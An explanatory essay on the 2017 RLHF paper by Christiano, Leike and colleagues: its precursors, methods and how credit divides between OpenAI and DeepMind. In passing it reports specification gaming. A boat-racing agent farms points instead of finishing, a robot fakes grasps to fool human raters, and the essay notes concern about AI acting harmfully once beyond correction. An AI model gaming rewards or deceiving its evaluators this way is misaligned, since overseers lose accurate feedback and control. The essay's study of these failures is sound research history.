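# "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" (2017): what OpenAI and DeepMind each contributed, and how to credit them

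## The 2017 paper, the two laboratories and the terms needed to discuss them

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, is a machine-learning paper about training a program on a task that nobody has defined in code. Three of its six authors worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind, and they posted the first version online on 12 June 2017. In one demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip. Every so often, a person watched two clips of the robot, each lasting one to two seconds, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again. The approach became the model for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers now use to train chat assistants.

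### Reinforcement learning and its vocabulary

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called the agent learns by trial and error in a world called the environment. In the 2017 paper, the environments were Atari video games and physics simulations of simple robots. At each small step in time, the agent receives an observation, such as the picture on the game screen or the robot's joint angles and speeds, and responds with an action, such as a joystick move or a set of forces on the joints. In ordinary RL, the environment also returns a number, the reward, which measures how well the agent is doing.

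The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to RL notes that people often use "policy" and "agent" interchangeably, since the policy is in effect the agent's brain. The "Deep" in the paper's title refers to deep RL, in which the policy is a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

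The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over a whole run. If r_t is the reward at step t, the simplest total is r_0 + r_1 + … + r_T. A common variant multiplies each r_t by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. Because the total matters rather than the reward at any one step, an agent can learn actions that earn nothing in themselves. For example, a crouch may bring no reward, but if it makes the next jump higher, a policy that includes it earns more overall.

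The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers, and normally a programmer writes it. OpenAI's staff wrote one for the backflip, as a comparison, and published it in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the laboratory's announcement of the paper. In simplified notation it reads:

reward = w × (1 + 0.3h + 0.1p + 0.05b)

Here w is the speed at which the robot's body rotates backwards, h is the height of the body, p measures the effort of the joints in the direction they are already moving, and b is the speed of backward travel. These quantities tend to accompany a backflip, but none of them defines one. The staff took two hours to write the formula, and they judged the resulting flip much less elegant than the one that came from human choices.

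Two hours of work is tolerable, but for many tasks it is unclear what reward function anyone would write. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A robot's reward must be a function of its sensor readings, and no obvious function of camera pixels and joint angles measures whether an egg is scrambled. A programmer can use a simpler rule that roughly captures the goal, but the agent may then satisfy the rule without achieving the goal.

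People do this too. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a teacher who rewards students for doing well on a homework assignment. One student copies another's answers and earns the reward without learning any of the material. The fault lies in the reward, which was based on correct answers when the teacher wanted students to learn.

An RL agent can find such gaps without intending to cheat. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they trained on a boat-racing game, with the game's score as its reward. They had expected an agent that scored well to finish the race. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and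 went the wrong way, but its average score was still 20 percent higher than human players'.

### From a written reward to a learned one

Researchers already had ways to avoid writing a reward function by hand. A person can demonstrate the task, and the agent can then either copy the demonstration or infer a reward function from it. This requires somebody who can perform the task, and a person has no easy way to show a one-legged robot how to flip. Alternatively, a person can watch the agent and reward it directly, but deep RL systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and having a person score all of it is impractical.

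Christiano and colleagues train a second neural network, the reward model, which they call a reward predictor. It learns from a limited number of human judgments to estimate how good a piece of behaviour is, and the agent trains on those estimates. The person answers a few hundred or a few thousand questions, while the reward model supplies a number at every step. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) describe this as separating learning the goal from learning the behaviour. They estimate that the person has to review only around 0.1 percent of what the agent does.

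A reward model can be wrong, just as a programmer can. People misjudge what they see, and the network also has to estimate rewards for situations that no one has judged. The method is useful because it lets non-experts work on the problem of specifying a goal, but it does not solve that problem.

A few more words recur in the literature:

- A **clip** is the short stretch of behaviour that a person watches. Christiano and colleagues call it a trajectory segment.
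- A **comparison** is one human judgment about a pair of clips. The person can prefer either clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them. The paper also refers to comparisons as queries or labels.
- **Synthetic feedback** consists of comparisons that a program makes in place of a person. The program reads the environment's true reward and prefers whichever clip earned more. It is only possible where a true reward exists, so it serves to test the method and cannot replace people on a task like the backflip.
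- **RLHF** is the whole family of methods that train a reward model on human judgments and then optimise a policy against it. The 2017 paper is one member of the family.

The difference between human and synthetic comparisons also matters for credit. A computer produces synthetic comparisons with almost no human effort, but for human comparisons somebody has to recruit people and explain the task to them, and those people then spend hours on it.

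### OpenAI and DeepMind in early 2017

OpenAI was then a little over a year old. When it announced its founding on 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit research company with no need to generate a financial return. It said it would encourage its staff to publish and would collaborate freely with other institutions. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs. Its backers had committed $1 billion, but the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the first few years. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* are consistent with this, showing expenses of $11.2 million for 2016 and $28.7 million for 2017. Contributions made up almost all of the income. OpenAI had 45 staff around the start of 2017, according to its *Team update*.

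DeepMind was older and larger than OpenAI, and was part of a corporation. Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded it in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for £400 million. Suleyman named Google's computing infrastructure as one of the attractions of the sale. After Google reorganised, DeepMind came under the new parent company, Alphabet. In December 2016 Shead, in *Alphabet's DeepMind unit could be expanded to 1,000 people*, put its staff at around 400, up from about 200 less than a year earlier. Business Insider later reported that Hassabis had given a figure of around 700 in 2017, and that staff costs were £200 million, several times OpenAI's total spending that year.

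These numbers are weak evidence that DeepMind did most of the work in any joint project. They describe whole organisations, and most of DeepMind's several hundred employees had nothing to do with this paper. How much each laboratory could have spent also doesn't show how much it did spend on one project with three authors from each side.

### The six authors

The byline lists, in order, Paul Christiano (OpenAI), Jan Leike (DeepMind), Tom B. Brown (OpenAI), Miljan Martic (DeepMind), Shane Legg (DeepMind) and Dario Amodei (OpenAI). Legg co-founded DeepMind. Amodei came to OpenAI from Google Brain, as OpenAI noted when he joined. Christiano was an intern at OpenAI before he became a full-time employee, and OpenAI announced that change and Brown's arrival in the same staff update.

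Brown's affiliation differs between versions of the paper. In the version for the NIPS conference of December 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues list him under Google Brain, with the footnote "Work done while at OpenAI." In the latest online version, posted in February 2023, they give a private email address for him and no employer. Google Brain and DeepMind were separate laboratories until they merged into Google DeepMind in 2023. Counting the printed affiliations in the conference version without the footnote gives two authors from OpenAI and four from Alphabet laboratories, but counting by where people worked on the project gives three and three. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues also place Brown at OpenAI, alongside Christiano and Amodei.

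### Why credit is in question

In June 2017 each laboratory published its own announcement and named the other's researchers in it. Interest in exactly how to divide credit for the paper, which was about robots and Atari games, grew later, once developers had made RLHF a standard part of training chat assistants. People then began to name a single researcher or laboratory as the inventor. Such claims affect reputations, as well as people's views about where this kind of research gets done, whether in a small nonprofit, in a laboratory funded by a large company, or in the universities that worked on the subject earlier.

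"Who invented it?" is hard to answer partly because it runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question of credit is who had the ideas. The method combines several: learning a reward function from human judgments, asking for comparisons rather than scores, showing short clips rather than whole runs, and using deep neural networks throughout. Different people may have thought of each. Christiano and colleagues write that others had considered the basic approach before, and they describe their key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep RL. Some of the credit for the ideas may therefore belong to people who worked at neither laboratory.

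Another question is who supplied the resources. The experiments needed simulators, software, computers, salaries and many hours of human judgment. An organisation can provide all of these to someone who has the central idea but no means to test it, without contributing any ideas itself. How much credit this deserves depends partly on how easily someone else could have provided the same resources. The counterfactual contribution of a person or laboratory is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. An experiment may be impossible without a simulator that anyone could download, but the counterfactual contribution of whoever installed it is very small.

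The paper's byline establishes that six people, three from each laboratory, presented the work jointly. It is compatible with an equal division of labour, but also with one laboratory writing most of the code and the other mostly giving advice. Nor does a byline necessarily include everyone who took part. The byline of OpenAI's announcement lists Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray. Ray is not an author of the paper, and Brown, who is, does not appear in the announcement's byline.

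## Where the ideas came from before 2017

University researchers were training agents from human judgments years before OpenAI and DeepMind began work on the 2017 paper. Christiano and colleagues cite ten papers from 2011 to 2016 on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, and they identify those closest to their own method. Much of the credit for the ideas therefore belongs to this earlier work, regardless of what each laboratory contributed.

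### Learning from approval

An early system called TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") used approval rather than comparisons. Knox and Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, introduced it in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) so that people who cannot program could teach a computer a task. A human trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve of its behaviour and another to disapprove.

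Other researchers had already given agents this kind of signal and used it directly as a reward. Knox and Stone instead had the agent learn an estimate, Ĥ(s, a), of how much the trainer would approve of action a in situation s. When the trainer presses a key, the agent compares the signal with its prediction and adjusts the estimate to reduce the error. At each step it takes the action with the highest predicted approval. If the trainer stops pressing keys, the agent keeps using its latest estimate.

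Some agents act too fast for a trainer to judge each action. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car with a weak engine has to roll back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to reach the top. The agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, so it has already taken more actions by the time the trainer reacts to one. Knox and Stone therefore spread the credit for each of the trainer's key presses over the actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before it.

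Nine people trained agents to play Tetris and nineteen trained agents on Mountain Car. On each task, at least a quarter of the trainers did not know how to program. By the third game, the Tetris agents averaged about 66 lines per game, while three of the four other learning programs that Knox and Stone list had learned almost nothing. Two of those programs later cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most of the Tetris trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, because they didn't think they could make the agent play any better.

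TAMER already used a learned model of human judgment in place of a programmed reward, but it used the model differently from the 2017 paper. A trainer who approves of a move has already considered where it will lead, so the agent only has to pick the move with the most predicted approval. A TAMER agent therefore learns to crouch only if the trainer approves of crouching, while an RL agent trained on the 2017 reward model has to discover for itself that crouching leads to more reward later. Christiano and colleagues treat TAMER as less closely related to their method and note that it dealt with much simpler tasks.

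### Learning from comparisons

In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag of Université Paris-Sud proposed learning from human comparisons. Their motivating problem was swarm robotics. An engineer may know how the swarm should behave as a whole but find it hard to say what reward each robot should get. The engineer can't easily demonstrate the behaviour either, but can watch two attempts and say which was better.

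In Akrour and colleagues' method, a robot carries out a behaviour and an expert ranks it against earlier ones. The program uses the rankings to estimate how good any behaviour is, then uses the estimate to find a new behaviour for the robot to try, and the cycle repeats. They tested the method on one robot in a maze and on two robots that interacted with each other.

A year later, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, tried to reduce the number of questions that the expert has to answer. Their program sorts the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters of similar readings, and it describes each run by the share of time that the robot spent in each cluster. It scores a run with the formula

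J(u) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_D u_D

where u₁ is the share of time in the first cluster, w₁ is the weight on that cluster, and D is the number of clusters. Suppose there are only two clusters, and the expert prefers a run that spent 30 percent of its time in the first to one that spent 70 percent there. The program then gives the first cluster a lower weight than the second. After each answer, it looks for weights that put every preferred run above the run it beat, as far as possible.

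Many sets of weights usually fit the expert's answers so far, and the program uses this uncertainty to choose which run to show next. For each candidate run, it scores the candidate and the best run so far under every set of weights that fits, keeping the higher score each time. It then averages these scores and shows the expert the candidate with the highest average. This favours runs that might be much better than the current best, even if they might also be worse. An exact calculation would take too long, so Akrour and colleagues used an approximation.

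They tested the program on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment, in which the agent chooses a drug dose each month for a year. After about 15 comparisons, it did as well as a method that started with an expert demonstration of the task. No human expert took part. For the cancer task, a program compared the runs and preferred whichever ended with the lowest total of tumour size and drug toxicity. The 2017 paper calls this kind of feedback synthetic.

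In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues presented the same loop as a general way to program a computer. The user only compares pairs of solutions. One component estimates what the user wants, allowing for some mistaken judgments, and another searches for a solution that satisfies the estimate.

Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, at Oregon State University, objected that the French group's 2011 method needed the expert to judge long runs. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), they proposed showing pairs of short clips, which they argued are easier for a person to judge. Both clips in a pair start from the same situation, and the expert picks the one closer to the behaviour they have in mind. The clips lasted ten or twenty time steps in three of the test tasks, and 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding,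 in the fourth, which was balancing a bicycle.

Wilson and colleagues assumed that the expert has some target policy in mind, θ*. For each clip, d is the average distance between what happens in the clip and what the target policy would have done from the same starting point. The probability that the expert prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

P(clip 1 preferred) = Φ((d₂ − d₁) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures how noisy the expert's answers are. If both clips are equally far from the target, the probability is one half. If clip 1 is much closer, it approaches 1. The program uses Bayesian inference to find target policies that would make the expert's answers likely, and then follows the most probable one it has found. It never learns a reward function, and it doesn't use reinforcement learning to find the policy.

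Wilson and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the clips. One was to draw two plausible target policies and look for a situation in which they would behave differently. Another was to estimate how much the answer to a question would change the program's estimate of the target policy. On Mountain Car, 50 questions chosen the second way taught the agent as much as more than 500 random ones. On another task, in which a two-part robot swings itself up into a handstand, 25 random questions were enough. An automated expert gave all the answers, using a target policy that the researchers had designed by hand.

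### What the 2017 authors borrowed and what they added

Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the "same basic approach" as the French papers of 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows the work at Oregon State. The loop of fitting a score to comparisons and searching for behaviour that scores well came from the French work, and the use of short clips came from Oregon State. The formula that connects comparisons to rewards goes back to a statistical model from 1952.

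| Work | What the person judges | What the program learns | Test tasks | Source of the judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone | Recent actions, by key press | Expected approval of each action | Tetris, Mountain Car | People |
| Akrour and colleagues (2012) | A whole run against the best so far | A weighted sum over clusters of readings | Mountain Car, simulated cancer treatment | A program |
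| Wilson and colleagues | Two short clips from the same start | A probable target policy | Four control problems | A program |
| Christiano and colleagues | Two short clips, usually from different starts | A reward function, as a neural network | Simulated robots, Atari games | People, and a program for comparison |

"Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" claims scale as its new contribution. It describes the earlier French experiments as involving small discrete problems and continuous ones with four degrees of freedom (independent ways the system can move). The robots in the 2017 experiments had dozens, and on Atari the reward model had to work from the screen images without anyone specifying which features mattered. The 2017 experiments also included a simple pole-balancing task because it was about as hard as the tasks in earlier work.

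Christiano and colleagues are a little unfair when they write that the French group relied on "hand-coded features". In the 2012 paper, the program formed its clusters automatically, which Akrour and colleagues point out requires no knowledge of the task. But Atari games are still much harder than Mountain Car, where the agent has to deal with only two numbers, the car's position and its speed. An Atari screen has thousands of pixels, and the same object can appear almost anywhere among them.

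Moving to harder tasks also meant changing the method. Wilson and colleagues could start a clip from any situation they liked, because they could reset their simulator and generate sensible starting points. Generating those is much harder in a complicated environment. For example, a competent robot is unlikely ever to reach a random arrangement of joint angles and speeds. Christiano and colleagues therefore took clips from whatever the agent was doing, so the two clips in a pair usually began in different situations. That makes a person's choice between them harder to interpret, since one clip may look better only because it started from a better position.

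Christiano and colleagues also replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. A few dozen answers can be enough to set a small number of weights, but a neural network that scores images needs far more. Using short clips made it practical to collect them. Christiano and colleagues report collecting about a hundred times as many comparisons as the French group, with less than ten times as much human time.

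So the claim to have scaled up learning from human preferences holds, and the scaling took real technical work. The claim is also a narrow one, since the six authors do not say they invented the approach.

### Christiano, Amodei and the case for human evaluation

On the OpenAI side, the ideas can be traced back furthest through Christiano. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he dates his first post on the subject to 2015. He says he already believed then that the simplest plausible way to make AI systems do what people want was to have humans rate the systems' actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train the systems to produce highly rated actions. The alternative he had in mind was to write down a formal definition of what humans value.

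Christiano also expected simple versions of this to run into trouble. People often can't predict an action's consequences. An AI system might also behave well while people can correct it, then do something harmful too quickly for anyone to respond. He was interested in more complicated methods that might address these problems, such as iterated amplification, in which people use AI systems to help them evaluate. But all such methods involve learning from expensive human judgments, so no one could build one until the basic version worked.

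According to Christiano, most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought even the basic version was impractical because human judgments seemed too expensive. They therefore had little interest in what might go wrong with the approach later, and he worked on RLHF partly to change that.

Christiano wrote this account years later to defend RLHF research against people who thought it had done harm, so he had a reason to stress the safety motive. But the 2017 paper supports him, since its introduction already describes communicating human goals to agents as a way to address concerns about misalignment between what people value and what RL systems pursue. The account is less informative about the method, because he describes human evaluation in general terms and doesn't mention the work in France, Oregon or Texas. It is therefore unclear when he came across that work or whether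 it influenced his views in 2015.

Christiano and Amodei had also worked together on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which they published in June 2016 with Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, John Schulman and Dan Mané. Amodei, Olah and Mané were then at Google Brain, Schulman was at OpenAI, Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley, and Steinhardt was at Stanford. One problem they described, which they called scalable oversight, is how to train an agent when properly judging its behaviour takes too much time or effort to do often. They suggested studying agents that can see their reward on only a small fraction of steps.

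The 2017 paper proposes one answer to that problem. Christiano and colleagues cite "Concrete Problems" for its concerns about misalignment and again when describing a failure in their own experiments, where an agent behaved bizarrely because its learned reward captured only part of the true one. Still, "Concrete Problems" is weak evidence that OpenAI had the ideas first. Only one of its six authors worked there at the time, and he is not an author of the 2017 paper. Three of the others worked at Google.

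### Leike, Legg and the cost of seeing a reward

Leike had worked on a related problem before the 2017 paper. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), which he wrote with three others, studies agents that must give something up to find out what reward they have earned. The four first presented the work at a workshop in 2016 and posted it online in 2020. They had in mind tasks such as driving in a busy city, where a human might have to supply the rewards while the agent acts. Because human time is expensive, the agent should ask only when the answer is worth having.

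The simplest case is a row of slot machines, each with a different, unknown payout rate. In the usual version of the problem, the agent picks a machine each round and sees what it pays. In Krueger and colleagues' version, the agent still collected the payout but had to pay a fee, c, to see it. In one experiment with 10,000 rounds, the chosen machine paid either 0 or 1 each round, and the fee was 2. The fee was therefore always higher than that round's payout, so paying it made sense only if the information improved many later choices.

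Because information loses value as the remaining rounds run out, the best strategy is to look for a while and then stop for good. Krueger and colleagues proposed that the agent should keep paying as long as

c × m < α × R

Here m is roughly the number of observations needed to change which machine the agent ranks best, R is the expected loss from committing to the machine it currently ranks best, and α is a constant that the programmer sets. This rule never quite beat all the alternatives, but its performance held up better than theirs when the fee changed.

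The researchers also tested agents that move through a sequence of situations, which is closer to ordinary RL. Some situations are unavoidable, like the opening position in chess, and an agent gains nothing by learning their reward. These tests used tiny environments, such as a chain of ten positions, and no human gave feedback.

This work shows that Leike was already thinking about how to use less human feedback. But Krueger and colleagues had the agent ask for a reward at a single step, and they used neither comparisons nor deep neural networks. Christiano and colleagues cite that paper and the French paper of 2012 when they explain how an agent should ideally choose its questions, but they leave that approach to future work and use a cruder one.

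The earlier paper also can't count as DeepMind's. Its byline lists Leike and Owain Evans at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, David Krueger at the University of Montreal, and John Salvatier at AI Impacts. Evans later read a draft of the 2017 paper.

Legg's earlier work bears on the idea less directly. He and Leike both wrote doctoral theses under Marcus Hutter, a reinforcement learning theorist; Leike's is from 2016. In 2007 Legg and Hutter proposed defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, with success measured by the reward the agent collects. Their definition takes the reward as given, whereas "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" addresses how an agent could get a suitable reward from people.

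Legg also co-wrote a 2015 paper in which DeepMind researchers trained a neural network to play Atari games from the images on the screen. The network used the game's score as its reward, so it learned nothing from human judgment. But the paper showed that deep RL could handle environments much more complicated than Mountain Car, and Christiano and colleagues cite it as one of the recent successes they hoped to extend to tasks without a written reward.

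Finally, Christiano and colleagues thank nine people for reading drafts, including Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot. Both were well qualified to comment, having worked with Layla El Asri and others on a 2016 paper about inferring a reward function from scores. That paper is one of ten that Christiano and colleagues cite on learning from ratings and rankings. But the acknowledgements don't include the readers' employers or suggestions, so they aren't evidence that DeepMind supplied the idea through these readers.

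### Whether either laboratory originated the idea

Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind originated the idea of learning what a person wants from comparisons and then searching for behaviour that satisfies it. The French group had published it by 2011, more than four years before OpenAI announced its founding. DeepMind existed by then, but university researchers wrote the French and Oregon papers.

The French group effectively learned a reward function, although a much simpler one than a neural network. A defender of the laboratories could dispute this because the group scored whole runs, and an RL algorithm needs a reward at each step. But the 2012 formula can supply one. Suppose the robot receives a reward of w₁ for every step in the first cluster, w₂ for every step in the second, and so on. Its average reward over the run then equals J(u), because u₁ is the share of steps spent in the first cluster,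 and likewise for the others. Akrour and colleagues note a similar link between rewards and scores when they compare their method with one that learns from demonstrations.

The safety reason for wanting such a method has a different history. Knox and Stone wanted to make teaching accessible and to save the agent from costly mistakes while it learned. The French and Oregon groups wanted to help experts who could neither write a reward function nor demonstrate the task. Christiano, unlike them, presented human feedback as a way to keep very capable AI systems in line with human values, and by his own dating he held this view in 2015. OpenAI announced its founding that December, so his first post predates the organisation unless it came in the last three weeks of the year. This is a reason to credit Christiano, but not OpenAI, which later employed him.

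Others had also worried about the problem. "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and "Concrete Problems" for the general concern about misaligned objectives. Russell had also worked with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others on a 2016 framework in which a robot tries to maximise a human's reward function. Christiano and colleagues say their method could be seen as a special case of this framework, in which the human can only state preferences.

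The two laboratories have their best claim to credit for judging that deep RL could make learning from human preferences work on hard problems. Christiano recalls that most researchers thought human feedback was too expensive. If he is right, trying it at this scale took some independence of mind. People at both laboratories had also seen firsthand what deep RL could do, Legg through the Atari work and Amodei through the boat-racing agent that he and Clark had trained at OpenAI.

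But by early 2017, several other groups had used large neural networks to learn rewards or behaviour from demonstrations, and Christiano and colleagues describe their own work as part of this trend. Demonstrations are a different kind of evidence from the comparisons Christiano and colleagues used, so these groups had not already done the same work, but they make it harder to treat the move to deep networks as an insight that only OpenAI or DeepMind could have had.

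## How the joint project was set up in 2017 and what each author is recorded as doing

Christiano began working full-time at OpenAI around the start of 2017. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he recalls thinking at the time that a project on learning from human feedback could have a large impact. He and his co-authors posted their paper on 12 June, so the work took less than six months if it began after he became full-time.

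He described the plan in a 2023 interview with TIME. The team wanted to show that an agent could learn goals that people can recognise but can't define precisely. They tried this in simulated robotics and games, the two areas where deep RL was most successful, which made the results easier to interpret. RL already worked well on such tasks when a program supplied the reward, so a failure would probably have meant a problem with the learned reward.

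### The decision to use human feedback at once

Christiano first thought of using synthetic feedback to test whether an agent could learn from a practical number of comparisons. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that using real people immediately would be more compelling.

The team used synthetic feedback as a benchmark for the human comparisons. Using it alone would have been far cheaper, but the paper would have been much weaker.

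Synthetic feedback alone would not have answered the main objection Christiano had met, that human judgments were too expensive. An experiment with synthetic feedback can show that an agent needs 700 comparisons rather than 700,000, but not that people can make those comparisons quickly and consistently after only a sentence or two of instruction. The Oregon State researchers had used only synthetic feedback in 2012, and the 2017 paper lists the lack of real human feedback among the limits of that work.

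The researchers also could not have trained the backflip, the paper's best-known demonstration, with synthetic feedback, because the task had no true reward for a program to use.

People make mistakes that a program with access to the true reward does not. In its announcement of the paper, OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if it was grasping. The researchers had to add thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. A program that read the gripper's actual position would never have rewarded the false grasp, so the researchers would not have seen it. Christiano was particularly interested in failures like this one because he already believed that the difficulty of judging an action's consequences might be a serious problem for this kind of training.

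Christiano reports Amodei's advice but doesn't say whom the experiment was meant to convince. Amodei's remarks from the time suggest it was his colleagues at OpenAI. Wiblin interviewed him for a careers podcast a few weeks after the paper came out (*Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, 2017). Amodei said that many of his colleagues cared about safety in the long run but doubted that anyone could do concrete work on it yet. He had been trying to change their minds, first with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and then with the new paper. Some still replied that it was ordinary machine-learning work and that they didn't see how it connected to much more capable systems. Amodei didn't mention the choice between synthetic and human feedback, so it is only an inference that he had these colleagues in mind when he made it.

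Amodei gave a broader reason for the project in another discussion that month. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's summary, he divided intelligence into making predictions, acting on them, and having complex goals. He said researchers had focused mostly on prediction and action because many hard problems, such as winning at Go, have goals that are simple to state. He thought it could be dangerous if methods for specifying goals fell too far behind, and offered the paper as an example of his group's work on the problem.

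The switch to human feedback is the best-documented decision in the project. Christiano's account is believable partly because he gives the credit to someone else, but it is one person's memory of a conversation with his manager, written down almost six years later. It is unknown whether anyone at DeepMind had a say in the decision.

### How DeepMind came into the project

Amodei had a diplomatic reason for working with DeepMind as well as a scientific one. Wiblin asked him how AI developers could avoid an arms race in which they neglected safety, and remarked that OpenAI seemed to collaborate a lot with DeepMind. Amodei replied that getting the two organisations to work together was part of the motivation. He had known some of DeepMind's founders for a while, and he thought conflict was less likely between laboratories whose leading people were friends and could settle disagreements directly.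 He had also been encouraging AI organisations to collaborate more, and believed he had succeeded. At the end of the interview, he recommended both DeepMind's safety team and his own to job-seekers.

Amodei said that building trust was part of the motivation for the collaboration, which makes it harder to infer the division of labour from the fact that the project was joint. Laboratories often collaborate because each has something the other needs, such as equipment or expertise, but a collaboration that is also meant to build trust may be worth having even when one side could have done the work alone. Amodei didn't suggest that DeepMind's role was symbolic.

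On DeepMind's side, the first-person evidence comes from two interviews with Leike, given about six years apart. The earlier one, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), appeared in March 2018. It probably took place in 2017, because Leike said the paper had come out "just recently" and Wiblin said he had interviewed Amodei a few months before.

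Leike said he spent about six months at the Future of Humanity Institute after his doctorate. He went there to do theoretical research but decided that experiments were more valuable, because few people in AI safety were doing them, and that DeepMind was a better place for them. DeepMind's technical safety team was very small when he applied, and all three of the company's founders interviewed him. He was still hoping for more colleagues when he spoke to Wiblin.

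Leike also said that DeepMind had "just started the collaboration" with OpenAI on technical safety and that the two were already doing follow-up work, so the 2017 paper seems to have been the partnership's first product. On the day the paper appeared, DeepMind (2017) called it part of an "ongoing collaboration", which fits Leike's description if the laboratories had only recently begun working together and meant to continue.

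Leike gave his second interview in 2023, on Wiblin's podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Wiblin asked whether Leike or OpenAI had helped come up with RLHF. Leike said yes, but that many people around the world had probably invented it, and that earlier researchers had mostly produced proofs of concept without deep learning. He said that he, Christiano and Amodei had each independently concluded that this was the right approach, and then collaborated on the 2017 paper.

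By then Leike was head of alignment at OpenAI, so he had no obvious professional reason to exaggerate DeepMind's work, although like anyone he may have overestimated his own part. His earlier research on agents that take a penalty to see their rewards makes it plausible that he reached the idea independently. But he didn't say exactly what the three had concluded, and they may all have thought that deep RL should learn from human feedback without having the same method in mind.

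Christiano describes an OpenAI project that began with a discussion between him and Amodei, while Leike describes people at two laboratories who were already thinking along the same lines. Both can be right. Neither man says how much OpenAI had built when the collaboration began, which would help to decide whether DeepMind was a founding partner or a later recruit. If Christiano already had a working system, DeepMind's researchers may mainly have helped to improve and test it, but if he had only a plan, they could have shaped the method from the start. Neither man says who contacted whom, either.

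Leike and Christiano both remember being unsure that the project would succeed. Leike told 80,000 Hours that he had started it thinking it more likely than not that they wouldn't get the method to work that well in the time they had. Christiano calls the result surprisingly successful. People can remember more doubt than they had once a project has succeeded, but the paper contains some evidence that time was short. Contractors made the comparisons for most of the robot tasks, but one author made them for two, which Christiano and colleagues attribute to "time constraints". If Leike's estimate was reasonable, turning the idea into a working system was a substantial part of the project, and whoever did that work deserves a good deal of the credit.

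Amodei told Wiblin in July 2017 that OpenAI's safety team consisted of himself and Christiano, out of a staff of about 55, and that a third person was due to join in a few weeks. Leike's team at DeepMind was also small.

### What the authors put in print

The names on the paper, with Christiano first and Amodei last, are not in alphabetical order or grouped by laboratory. Machine-learning researchers usually put the person who did the most work first and often put a senior colleague last, which would fit Christiano and Amodei, his manager. However, the authors don't explain the order or mark any contributions as equal.

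The affiliations show where the authors worked in 2017, except for Brown, who did the work at OpenAI but isn't listed under it in either the conference version or the latest online version, from February 2023. The online version still lists Christiano at OpenAI, which he had left two years earlier, and Leike at DeepMind, which he had left to join OpenAI.

In the online version, Christiano and colleagues thank OpenAI and DeepMind for a supportive research environment and for encouraging the collaboration. This shows that both employers approved of the project, but not what either of them spent on it.

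"Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" has no statement in its main text or acknowledgements listing each author's contributions, such as who designed the method or wrote the code. The authors write "we" throughout, including where they say that they implemented the algorithm, so a reader can't tell whether one person programmed it or all six did.

### The record for each author

Christiano has the strongest documented claim to have started the project on OpenAI's side. He wanted to do it, he had been writing about the underlying idea since 2015, and his name comes first on the paper. He told TIME that his doctorate was in learning theory and that theoretical research was his natural strength. He did experiments at OpenAI largely because empirical work on alignment was so undeveloped. There is no record of how much of the code or text he wrote.

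Leike, a member of DeepMind's technical safety team, discussed the experiments in detail with Wiblin soon after they were finished. He explained that when people stopped giving feedback while the agent was still learning, the agent began to behave in ways the reward model had never encountered. The model confidently gave those behaviours the wrong rewards, and the agent learned to do strange things. He also said the team had not tried adding a mechanism to detect unfamiliar behaviour. He evidently knew the work well, but he too said "we" and didn't say which parts he did himself.

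The first two authors both came from theoretical research. Theorists can write code, but getting a deep RL system to work takes a lot of practical skill, and it would be useful to know who supplied it. Leike told Wiblin that DeepMind employed research engineers who worked with researchers on implementation, which left the researchers more time for conceptual questions. He was describing how DeepMind worked in general, so his account doesn't establish that a DeepMind engineer wrote code for this project.

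Amodei named Brown as one of the paper's authors but didn't count him as a member of OpenAI's safety team in July 2017. Brown helped run the human labelling, but Christiano, Leike and Amodei don't describe what he did in their recollections.

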